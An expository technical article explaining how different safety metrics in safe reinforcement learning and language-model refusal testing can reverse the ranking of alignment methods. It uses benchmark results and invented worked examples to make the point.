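# How the choice of safety metric changes which alignment method appears to win

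## What a safety metric is and how it produces a ranking

A safety metric is a rule that turns a record of an AI system's behaviour into one number, which people use to judge how safe the system is. For a self-driving car it might be the number of collisions per thousand kilometres, and for a chatbot the share of dangerous requests it helps with. Researchers use these numbers to compare alignment methods. Here, an alignment method is any training or design technique for keeping an AI system within limits that people have set, which includes both algorithms that teach a robot to steer around hazards and the safety training of language models.

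The same record of a model's behaviour can yield many different scores, depending on what the evaluator counts as unsafe and how they add it up. Changing the metric can therefore cause a rank reversal, in which two methods swap places even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. An episode is one complete run of a task. The policy is the trained rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a second number at every step, called the cost, which is above zero if the step was unsafe and zero otherwise.

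Much of the present practice goes back to 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei presented Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Safety Gym is a set of simulated arenas where a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. Ray and colleagues prefer to keep reward and cost separate and to put a ceiling on the cost. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but they argue that nobody can tell before training which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

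The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step in a world where what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a cost limit, d. The problem is then to find the policy that will

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

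where r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step, and E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The quantity on the right is the expected cost. A policy whose expected cost is at or under d is feasible. Some versions multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that late harm weighs less than early harm; Safety Gym's evaluation leaves this discount out.

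In the Safety Gym experiments, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit d was 25. A policy could therefore be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps, on average, and still count as feasible. Seven years later, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used the same limit of 25 in *CRAX*, which introduced a faster set of simulated robot tasks. They call a ceiling on expected cost the most widely adopted formulation in the field, and it is the only one they test.

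Feasibility only sorts policies into two groups, so a ranking needs a further rule. Ray and colleagues place every feasible policy above every infeasible one. Between two feasible policies, one beats the other if it is better on reward or cost and at least as good on the other measure. Many pairs have no winner under this rule. Tomilin and colleagues instead count how often each method was feasible across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and how often it had the highest reward among the feasible methods. PPO-Lagrangian, which raises a penalty on cost while cost exceeds the limit, was feasible in 96% of cases but had the top reward in only two. P3O, another penalty method, was feasible in 71% and had the top reward in eight, so the two counts rank these methods in opposite orders.

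Language models rarely come with a cost signal, so testers construct one from the models' answers to test requests. They send the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, often harmless ones that sound dangerous, and a judge labels each answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. Its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, similar to the attack success rate in other papers. Its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refused. Across 21 models with downloadable weights, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). The AI company Anthropic tests in a similar way, with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model scored worst of five models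 on harmful requests and best on harmless ones when testers accessed it directly, without standing instructions.

### Five choices inside a metric

Defining a safety metric involves five choices: which events count, how heavily to weight their severity, how to combine them, over what period to collect them, and which situations to test. Papers tend to argue for one or two of these choices and take the rest from a benchmark.

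What counts as an event can be nearly arbitrary. In Safety Gym's "Goal" task, knocking into a vase counts as a safety violation in the harder constrained version but not in the easier one. Text is harder to classify because a single answer can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) first checks for usable help toward the harmful goal, and counts an answer that contains it as harmful even if the answer also includes a warning. Answers that degenerate into repetition, or that a judge cannot classify, stay in the total but count neither as refusals nor as harmful help. The refusal rate can therefore fall without any rise in harmful help, which would look like a loss of safety in a paper that reports only refusals.

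People who agree on what is unsafe may still disagree on how severe it is. Safety Gym's standard tasks avoid this problem by using a cost of 0 or 1. CRAX has several kinds of cost. For a robot that must keep under a speed limit, the default cost is 1 for any step over the limit, and an alternative cost is proportional to the excess speed. Suppose the limit is 2 metres per second. A robot that runs at 2.1 for 100 steps has a cost of 100 under the default and 10 under the alternative. One that runs at 4 for 20 steps has a cost of 20 under the default and 40 under the alternative. The second robot therefore looks safer under the default, and the first looks safer under the alternative. In another CRAX task, where a walking robot must not step into marked zones, the cost grows with the square of the depth, so a foot a tenth of the way from the edge to the centre adds a hundredth of the cost of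 a foot at the centre.

Tests of language models often record how severe a failure is and then discard that information. HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, has two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale and averages their grades. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) converts these averages to pass or fail, and an answer passes only if both graders gave it full marks. This is defensible for a cautious audit, but it means that an answer one grader marked slightly below full marks gets the same result as one that gives complete instructions for an attack.

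Once each event has a weight, someone has to combine the events into one number, and here the literature is richest. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven forms that a safety requirement can take:

- The expected total cost of an episode stays under a limit.
- The expected number of steps in unsafe states stays under a limit.
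- The probability that an episode touches an unsafe state at all stays under a limit.
- The expected cost of each step stays under a limit for that step.
- The total cost of an episode stays under a limit with probability 1.
- The cost of every step stays under one fixed limit with probability 1.
- The cost of every step stays under a limit that may change from step to step, again with probability 1.

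Conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of episodes, is a further option that Ray and colleagues mention.

Requirements on an average let bad episodes hide behind good ones. Those that must hold with probability 1 do not, and Wachi and colleagues note the price, which is usually a lower reward. The requirement on the probability of any violation is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often replace it with something easier by way of the inequality

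P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

If the right-hand side is under the limit, the left-hand side is too. The substitution is therefore cautious, and it is far too cautious when unsafe steps come in long runs, because one bad episode then adds hundreds of steps to the count on the right but only one case to the count on the left. Some chatbot tests use a measure similar to the left-hand side. For long conversations, Anthropic reports the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a conversation with one lapse and a conversation with ten each count as one failure.

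The period over which safety is measured matters most for systems that learn while they act. A robot that trains in a real building can break things long before training ends. Ray and colleagues therefore measure the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps, a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They defend it because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened, but concede that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

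Their own results contain a small reversal on this point. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian, which puts the same kind of adjustable penalty on a different learning algorithm. One measure was the amount by which the cost at the end of training exceeded the limit, on a scale where an algorithm that ignores safety has 1. TRPO-Lagrangian had the better figure, 0.018 against 0.026. On the cost rate over the whole of training, PPO-Lagrangian was better, 0.245 against 0.265. The gap in the first pair is tiny and rests on three training runs per task, so it would be rash to read much into who won. (The two measures also differ in more than their period, since the first ignores any cost below the limit.)

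In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on a task where a humanoid robot must move forward under a speed limit. All four were within the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, and P3O's average overshoot across training was larger than the limit itself. These violations matter if the training happens on a physical robot rather than only in simulation.

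The ranking also depends on the situations in which the methods are tested. Safety Gym rearranges its arenas at random before every episode so that a policy cannot memorise a safe route, but the order of the methods can still change with the robot. With the simple "Point" robot, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian, 0.014 against 0.054 on the same scale as before. With the wheeled "Car" robot, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by less, 0.004 against 0.022. In tests of language models, the selection of requests has a similar effect. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* starts from a pool of 390 requests and keeps the 296 that are clearly harmful, dropping those that have legitimate uses, merely break a policy or are not harmful. On a set like that, a model that refuses everything faintly suspicious loses most of the advantage or disadvantage it would get from refusing borderline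 requests.

The ranking of two models can also depend on whether they are tested with a system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without one, 94.67% of its answers to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. With the system prompt from the company's consumer chatbot, Fable 5.1 reached 99.53% and Opus 5 reached 98.54%. Both gaps are larger than the stated margins of error. Which model ranks as safer therefore depends on whether the test is meant to represent developers who use the model directly or members of the public who use the chatbot. This is a looser reversal than the others, because the system prompt changes what the models write as well as how the test samples it.

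### Comparing policies and comparing methods

Each training run of a method produces one policy, and these policies differ somewhat because each run begins from a different random starting point, or seed. A table with one row per method makes it easy to confuse the method with a single policy it produced. More test episodes give a more precise estimate of how safe one policy is, but they don't show how the next policy trained with the same method would behave.

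Tomilin and colleagues deal with the two separately. They run 128 test episodes for each final policy and train ten policies per method. To find out how many seeds a fair comparison needs, they trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it improved only slowly after that. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower margin than 20 did because the first three runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped at three would have had no sign that the margin was too narrow. The Safety Gym results use three seeds each.

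A row in a results table also doesn't show how much a method's scores depend on its settings. In one CRAX task, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that controls how far a policy may move in a single update. The reward of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which took all three past FOCOPS, one of the two strongest methods in the main comparison. Costs were less sensitive to settings, and for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, among others, they stayed near the limit across most of them. The safety of those methods therefore probably depends more on the method than on the tuning, which isn't true of their rank by reward.

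A comparison of methods also has to average over tasks whose costs are on different scales. Ray and colleagues divide each task's figures by those of an algorithm that ignores cost, then average the results over tasks and seeds. This is reasonable, but it gives equal weight to tasks where that algorithm does little damage and tasks where it does a great deal.

Studies of language models mostly compare policies, meaning the finished models that training produces. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 of these and found that models from the same family resemble each other across generations. They suggest that the safety objectives used after the main training explain more of the behaviour than model size or design. They may well be right, but families also differ in their data and in many other ways, and nobody retrained the same model under two objectives to check.

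### Three methods and three columns

A hypothetical example shows how changing the metric can reverse a ranking. Three methods, A, B and C, each produce a policy, and each policy runs for 100 test episodes of 1,000 steps.

Method A has two consecutive unsafe steps in every episode, each with a cost of 1. Method B has one unsafe step with a cost of 20 in each of 5 episodes, and it comes close to harm in 60 other episodes. Method C has 300 consecutive unsafe steps in only one episode, each with a cost of 1, and it comes close to harm in 10 other episodes.

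Method A has a mean cost of 2 per episode, since every episode has the same cost. Method B has a total cost of 5 × 20 = 100, or 1 per episode. Method C has a total cost of 300, or 3 per episode.

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Mean cost per episode | Largest cost in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | **2** |
| B | 5 | **1** | 20 |
| C | **1** | 3 | 300 |

Lower is better in every column, and the bold figures mark the winners. Method C wins on the number of episodes with a violation, method B on the mean, and method A on the largest cost. All three columns measure the same behaviour, and none of them shows episodes that came close to harm.

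All three methods have a mean cost far below Safety Gym's limit of d = 25, so they all satisfy the constraint in the constrained Markov decision process and are ranked by reward alone. A requirement that no episode's cost exceed 25 would rule out method C, but 100 episodes cannot prove that the other two methods would always meet it.

Which column to use depends on facts outside the table. If every violation, however small, stops a production line for an inspection, method C is the best choice. If small scrapes heal and a cost of 300 means a death, method A is best, even though it has a violation in every episode. Method B suits an owner who pays for damage in proportion to its amount and can afford an occasional large loss. These records are invented, with numbers chosen so that each method wins once. They show that rankings can reverse, but not that reversals are common among real methods.

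## Counting violations: what counts, against which limit, and over what period

To count violations, someone has to decide what one violation is, how many to allow, and whether to count during training or only afterward. The count can still seem like the simplest safety metric because it ignores how bad each violation was.

### Unsafe steps and unsafe episodes

Researchers mostly count either unsafe steps or unsafe episodes, meaning episodes with at least one unsafe step. Write c(i,t) for the cost at step t of episode i. Then

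unsafe steps = Σᵢ Σₜ 1{c(i,t) > 0}

unsafe episodes = Σᵢ 1{c(i,t) > 0 for at least one t},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The invented methods A, B and C, with 100 test episodes each, come out like this:

| Method | Unsafe steps | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 |
| B | **5** | 5 |
| C | 300 | **1** |

Method B has the fewest unsafe steps, but method C has the fewest unsafe episodes, even though C has more unsafe steps than the other two methods combined. Each of B's five unsafe steps had a cost of 20, but neither count measures the size of the cost.

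Counting the steps in violation makes sense for harm that grows with time, such as a warehouse robot blocking a fire exit. If the first violation does all the damage, as when a robot knocks a vase off a table, it makes sense to count the episodes with a violation instead.

A step count also depends on how often the robot's controller acts. In CRAX, one step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simple Point robot and 0.05 seconds for the six-legged Spider, so one second of unsafe behaviour is 125 steps for Point and 20 for Spider. An episode has 200 steps for a robot arm that reaches for targets and 2,000 for a humanoid under a speed limit, but Tomilin and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for both. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the arm can spend up to an eighth of its episode in violation without exceeding the limit, and the humanoid up to an eightieth.

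Some researchers end the episode at the first violation, which makes the two counts equal. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, do this with four simulated robots, whose episodes end if they fall over or, for one of them, if the head touches the ground. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, changed Safety Gym's tasks in the same way because they think it matches real work more closely. Under this rule, methods A, B and C would have 100, 5 and 1 unsafe steps. C would go from worst to best on the step count, and nothing it did before the violation would have changed. (That holds only for policies that are already trained. An agent that trains under the rule also loses whatever reward it could have collected after the violation, so it may learn to behave differently.)

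When episodes differ in length, the ranking can also depend on whether violations are counted per episode or per step. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps unless a violation ends it. One policy fails at step 900 of every episode. Another fails at step 10 in eight episodes out of ten and completes the other two. The second has the lower rate per episode, 80% against 100%, but the higher rate per step. Its ten episodes total only 2,080 steps, so it has one violation every 260 steps, while the first has one every 900.

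It isn't always clear when a violation begins, either. A car that is too close to a pedestrian and moving too fast to stop hasn't hit them yet, but it will whatever the driver does. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable. They class it as unsafe in their theory but count only the violations that follow in their experiments. This is practical because an engineer can usually list the states that count as accidents, but would need to know exactly how the system moves to list the states that lead to them. Counting steps from when a collision becomes unavoidable would add more steps for a fast car than for a slow one, even if each had one collision.

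### The share of tasks on which a method is feasible

One way to summarize results across many tasks is to count the tasks on which a method stays within the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues do this for seven safe methods and for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost. They test each method on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 cases, and train it for 500 million steps per run with ten seeds. A method wins a case if it has the highest reward among the methods that stay within the limit.

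| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Feasible cases | Share feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | increases a penalty while cost is over the limit and relaxes it otherwise | **8** | 17 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | keeps each policy update small and bounds the expected cost | 6 | 20 | 83% |
| CRPO | improves reward when cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't | 3 | 14 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | learns a penalty weight that rises while cost is over the limit | 2 | **23** | **96%** |
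| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 3 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | adjusts the Lagrangian penalty with a controller that damps its swings | 1 | 19 | 79% |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 12 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | tells the agent how much of its cost allowance is left | 1 | 6 | 25% |

The feasibility column counts each infeasible case as one failure, no matter how far its cost exceeds the limit. By that measure, P3O is less reliable than PPO-Lagrangian, though it collects more reward. The costs behind the table make P3O look better. In its seven infeasible cases, its average cost was between 25.2 and 29.0, at most 16% over the limit, while one of PPOCost's infeasible cases had an average cost of 418.

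A policy can also be feasible simply because it does very little. At the highest level of one task, the Spider robot has to walk while keeping four of its six feet off the ground. Five methods were feasible there, with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, but P3O's reward was only 0.1 and the other four had 0.0. P3O's eight wins therefore include a case in which it hardly learned the task. FOCOPS was feasible at every level of the humanoid speed-limit task, but at the lowest level its reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

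The wins column has the opposite problem, because some tasks barely test safety. PPO, which does not optimize for safety, has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian. Its wins came on the easiest version of a task where a humanoid must stay under a low ceiling and the middle version of one where a walking robot must avoid marked zones. In both, a policy that ignored cost happened to keep it under 25, so the safe methods gained no advantage from limiting it.

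The share of feasible cases can change greatly with difficulty. PPO-PID was feasible on all eight tasks at the first difficulty level, four at the second and seven at the third. PPO-Lagrangian was feasible on seven tasks at the first level and all eight at the second and third. A paper that tested only the first level would have named PPO-PID the safer method.

Finally, a method can be feasible in a case even if many of its policies aren't, because the limit applies to the average over seeds. Suppose five training runs produce policies with an expected cost of 8 and five produce policies with an expected cost of 40. The average is 24, so the method passes, but someone who trains it once has an even chance of getting a policy well over the limit. Reporting the share of runs that end under the limit would reveal this risk.

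### The cliff at the cost limit

CRAX picks its winners, and many other papers choose which figures to bold, by the rule "best reward among feasible methods". The rule discards every method over the limit and then ranks the rest by reward alone. A method's standing therefore doesn't change as its cost rises from 0 to just under the limit, but once its cost exceeds the limit, the method is excluded from the ranking.

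Changing the cost limit can change which method wins, even when the policies stay the same. Suppose methods A, B and C have rewards of 20, 10 and 30, and mean costs of 2, 1 and 3. If the winner is the method with the highest reward among those within the limit, then B wins at a limit of 1, A wins at 2, and C wins at 3.

Several results in CRAX are very close to the cost limit. On the easiest version of the Point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian (reward 34.3, cost 24.9) beat FOCOPS (reward 37.2, cost 25.1). On the hardest version of the robot arm task, FOCOPS (reward 125.4, cost 24.2) beat CRPO, which had a reward of 140.0 and a cost that rounds to 25.0. A cost gap as small as the 0.2 in the first comparison is well within the variation between seeds.

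The same thing happens in a paper that introduces a new method. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, present an algorithm of that name, which adds an extra correction to a Lagrangian method whenever cost is over the limit. They test it on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds. In one of these, CarGoal, a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The limit is 25, and the results for CSPO and four of its competitors are as follows (IPO, APPO and EPO are other penalty methods):

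| Method | Reward | Cost | Feasible at 25 | Feasible at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 27.70 | 26.8 | no | yes |
| IPO | 27.41 | 27.1 | no | no |
| CSPO | 27.11 | 24.0 | yes | yes |
| APPO | 26.00 | 24.97 | yes | yes |
| EPO | 25.05 | 25.2 | no | yes |

At a limit of 25, CSPO comes first. At 27, PPO-Lagrangian would lead these five, and IPO would be just over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 26.8, with a margin of error of 2.0, so its true cost may not exceed 25. On PointGoal, the same kind of task with a simpler robot, raising the limit would put neither method ahead of CSPO, which had a reward of 23.79, against 21.78 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23.35 for IPO.

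A similar exercise with CRAX gives some idea of how much the rule depends on the exact limit. Judging the averages Tomilin and colleagues published against 27 instead of 25 changes the winner in four of the 24 cases. CRPO goes from three wins to five, P3O drops from eight to seven, PPO-Lagrangian drops from two to one, and FOCOPS stays at six after losing two and gaining two. P3O still has the most wins. The feasibility column changes more. PPO-PID goes from 79% to 100%, level with PPO-Lagrangian, because all five of its infeasible cases were under 27.

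These calculations change the limit but keep the same policies, whereas training with a new limit would change the policies too. PPO-Lagrangian's penalty would adjust to the higher limit, so its cost would probably rise and might again end up slightly over. CSPO could incur two more units of cost in pursuit of reward. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that its cost followed the limit on every task. Its reward fell much more when they tightened the limit by ten than it rose when they loosened it by ten. Belouadah and colleagues also retrained CSPO at several limits, on PointGoal, and it adapted to them. But neither group retrained the competing methods at the new limits, so we don't know which method would win on CarGoal if all were trained with a limit of 27.

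There is still a reasonable case for a hard limit. Without one, a high enough reward can make up for any amount of danger. On the easiest version of a CRAX task where the Point robot pushes a block, PPO had a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, and FOCOPS had 64.3 at 24.4. A ranking by reward alone would put PPO first because of a 0.2 difference. Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If the limit is set at that point, a method with a cost of 5 deserves no more credit for safety than one with a cost of 24.

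Benchmark limits seldom reflect real tolerances. A limit of 25 unsafe steps, for example, doesn't come from any study of what a robot or its surroundings can withstand. The rule then favours methods that use up their whole allowance. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with SACLag, which applies the same kind of penalty to a learning algorithm that reuses old experience. On two of the four tasks, SACLag settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowance and had the higher reward, so PPO-Lagrangian wins both under the rule. An owner who has to repair the robot after every unsafe step would choose SACLag, unless the extra reward was worth a great deal.

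An easy remedy, which both papers use, is to report reward and cost side by side so that readers can apply their own limit. Training every method at several limits and plotting reward against cost is more informative, but it multiplies the compute needed by the number of limits.

### Violations during training

All the counts so far apply to policies that have finished learning. An agent that learns by trial and error also commits violations during training, and until 2019 researchers had no agreed way to report them. Some compared graphs of cost over training by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted every time the agent entered an unsafe state.

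The protocol that Ray and colleagues proposed with Safety Gym has three measures: the final policy's average reward, its average cost, and the cost rate, ρ, over all of training. They wanted the cost rate to include everything the agent did while learning, rather than its behaviour in separate test episodes. If an episode has T steps, the average training episode was within the cost limit d when ρ × T ≤ d. In Safety Gym, that means a rate of at most 0.025.

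The cost rate and the final cost can rank methods differently, as they did for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian across all 18 Safety Gym tasks, but this depends on which tasks are included. On the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend to people with little computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by less at the end (0.025 against 0.056 on their normalised scale) and also had a slightly lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323).

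A different approach is to count only the cost above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues call their version cumulative violation:

CumViol = 1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where the integral runs over training from step T₀ to step T₁, and C(t) is the policy's average cost per episode after t steps. A value of 0 means that the cost never went over the limit, and a value of 0.5 means that the overshoot, averaged over all of training, was half the limit. Periods under the limit count as zero, so they can't make up for periods over it.

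The two measures can rank training runs in opposite orders. Suppose the limit is 25 and episodes have 1,000 steps. One run has a cost of 24 per episode throughout training. Another has a cost of 75 for the first tenth of training and 5 after that. The first run has a cumulative violation of 0 and a cost rate of 0.024. The second has a cumulative violation of 0.2, because its cost is over the limit by 50, twice the limit itself, for a tenth of training. But its average cost is 12, half that of the first run, so its cost rate is 0.012.

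Ray and colleagues rejected measures that count only cost above the limit. They argue that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so a measure should include cost below the limit too. This is hard to reconcile with their point about saturation, which implies that cost below the limit is harmless. Which argument applies depends on the task. A motor may overheat only above a certain load, but scratches on furniture have no such threshold.

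CRAX's cumulative violation results cover only the first difficulty level and four of the methods: P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID. P3O had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks and tied on two where no method ever exceeded the limit. The exception was the task in which the Point robot circles inside a boundary. P3O also learned fastest on average. Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed by the area under the reward curve as a fraction of the best final reward, and P3O scored 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. The method with the most wins thus explores more dangerously than the other three, and this may be part of why it learns faster, though nobody tested that directly.

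PPO-PID violated the cost limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded it. On the humanoid speed-limit task, FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that stayed within the limit throughout training, but it hardly learned to move, so this is weak evidence that it enforces the limit well.

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger reversal between training and testing. Their method, DEA-RRL, first learns a recovery policy from recorded data. The recovery policy then takes over whenever the main policy is about to do something that looks too risky. RRL is an older method of the same kind. WCSAC learns by acting, with a penalty on its worst outcomes, and SAC learns by acting and ignores safety. IQL learns entirely from recorded data and never acts during training. These are the results for the wheeled robot's goal task, in which any violation ended the episode:

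| Method | Violations in training | Test episodes with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14,850 | 73% | 16.7 |
| WCSAC | 6,199 | **3.5%** | **18.7** |
| RRL | 1,006 | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| DEA-RRL | 786 | 9.1% | 15.4 |
| IQL | **0** | 94% | 11.4 |

WCSAC was the safest method in testing but had almost eight times as many violations in training as DEA-RRL. Their ranking reverses in this way on three of the five tasks in the paper. On the other two, DEA-RRL was safer in both training and testing. The test figures deserve some caution because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the methods' safety thresholds to make them about equally safe after training. The training gap of several thousand violations is too large for this adjustment to explain.

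IQL shows how little a training count can mean on its own. It had no violations in training because it took no actions, and it then had one in almost every test episode. Its zero also depends on where the counting starts. The recorded data came partly from an ordinary SAC run and partly from a robot taking random actions, and Zhang and colleagues wanted it to contain many different accidents so that the recovery policy could learn to recognise them. The training counts of IQL, RRL and DEA-RRL include none of these accidents. Leaving them out is fair if the data already exists or comes from a simulator, but if someone has to crash a real robot to collect it, the count should include those crashes.

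Thomas and colleagues avoid choosing between the two periods. They plot each method's reward against its total violations so far, which shows how much each method had learned by its hundredth violation. Their own method learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to look ten steps ahead, so it can predict some violations without causing them first.

How much violations during training matter depends mainly on where the training takes place. On a physical robot, each one is a real event. A Safety Gym run of 10 million steps that stayed exactly at the cost limit throughout would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues expected this to become a pressing problem because they thought people and other complex surroundings would be too hard to simulate, so training would move into the real world. Thomas and colleagues also want safety during learning as well as afterwards, and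 mention healthcare, driving and robotics.

Violations in a simulator hurt nobody, and Ray and colleagues agree that they are usually no concern. CRAX's training runs would hardly be possible outside a simulator. The humanoid's steps last 0.015 seconds, so 500 million of them would take a single robot about 87 days without a break. A team that trains in simulation and releases only the final policy has little reason to prefer PPO-Lagrangian to P3O because of P3O's violations during training.

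The training record still matters, though. If a method's cost is still moving above and below the limit when training stops, its final cost depends partly on when it stopped. Belouadah and colleagues guard against this by averaging the cost over the last fifth of training. They also report how often the average cost exceeded the limit during training, leaving out the first 30%, when almost any method is still learning what to avoid.

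Unsafe behavior can also persist after the training that produced it. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without regard to cost on the hardest versions of several tasks, then used the safe methods to continue training its policy for the second half. On the robot arm task, every safe method except FOCOPS was over the cost limit at the end. The unsafe start helped on the task where a walking robot must avoid marked zones. Methods that trained safely from the beginning were too conservative on that task and left much of their cost allowance unused, while those that started from PPO's policy made better use of it.

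## Average harm and worst-case harm

Most safety metrics in reinforcement learning, apart from violation counts, account for severity. They start from the total cost of each episode and differ in how they combine episodes into one number. A hundred scrapes and one serious crash count equally in an average if their costs add up to the same total, while only the crash matters in a worst-case measure.

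### Six ways to limit the cost of an episode

Write X for the total cost of an episode, d for a limit on cost and s for a share of episodes, such as 5%. A safety requirement can then take six main forms:

- A limit on the expected cost, E[X].
- A limit on the probability of a violation, P(X > 0).
- A limit on the value at risk, VaRₛ, which is the smallest cost z such that at least a share 1 − s of episodes cost z or less. It marks where the worst share begins.
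- A limit on the conditional value at risk, CVaRₛ, which is the average cost over the worst share s of episodes.
- An almost-sure limit, which requires X ≤ d with probability 1.
- A limit on the maximum, which is the largest cost in the episodes that somebody actually ran.

For the invented methods A, B and C, if their 100 test episodes stand for everything they would ever do, the figures are:

| Measure | A | B | C |
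|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | **1** | 3 |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 5% | **1%** |
| VaR, worst 5% | 2 | **0** | **0** |
| CVaR, worst 5% | **2** | 20 | 60 |
| Maximum | **2** | 20 | 300 |

Only B has a mean cost of at most 1.5, only C has violations in at most 2% of episodes, and only A has no episode with a cost above 5. All three limits sound like reasonable requirements, and the choice among them determines which method passes.

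VaR is 0 for both B and C because at least 95% of their episodes have no cost, and it would still be 0 if C's one bad episode had a cost of 300,000. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses CVaR because it can distinguish such tail events. CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, which means, among other things, that the risk of two systems together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR can break this rule. For example, if two independent robots each have a 4% chance of a cost of 100, each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level, but the pair has a VaR of 100 because the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

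A policy whose cost never exceeds a limit d has a CVaR of at most d, and a policy with a CVaR of at most d has a mean cost of at most d. Neither implication works in reverse. With Safety Gym's limit of 25, a policy could have a cost of 500 in one episode out of 20 and zero in the rest, and still meet the limit on mean cost.

### Where A overtakes B

CVaR depends on the share s, and the ranking can change with it. Method B has a total cost of 100 per 100 episodes, all of it in five of them. If s is 5% or more, the worst share includes all five, so its average is

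CVaRₛ(B) = 100 / (100 × s) = 1/s.

Method A's CVaR is 2 for every s, since all its episodes are alike. B is therefore safer while 1/s is below 2, which means while s is above one half. At one half they tie, and for any smaller share A wins. (Below 5%, B's CVaR stays at 20.)

| Share of episodes averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 2 | **1** | 3 |
| 50% | **2** | **2** | 6 |
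| 10% | **2** | 10 | 30 |
| 5% | **2** | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | **2** | 20 | 300 |

CVaR thus ranges from the mean at one end to the maximum at the other. Method C doesn't win at any point in that range, because its only strength is that it seldom fails, and CVaR reflects failure frequency only to the extent that the mean already does.

Papers often describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, restrict that description to costs that vary continuously, and the restriction matters. B's VaR at 5% is 0, every episode costs at least 0, and so the description gives B a "CVaR" of 1, which is just its mean. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, avoid the problem by sorting 100 test episodes by cost and averaging the ten most expensive. (Notation varies too. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10%, while Hou and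 colleagues write 95 for the worst 5%.)

Because costs are never negative, the worst share of episodes can't contain more than the total cost. It follows that

CVaRₛ ≤ E[X] / s.

A policy reaches this ceiling when all of its cost falls within the worst share of episodes, as with B and C at 5%. The inequality also gives a crude way to control the tail with an average. If the worst tenth of episodes must average no more than 25, an overall mean of at most 2.5 is enough.

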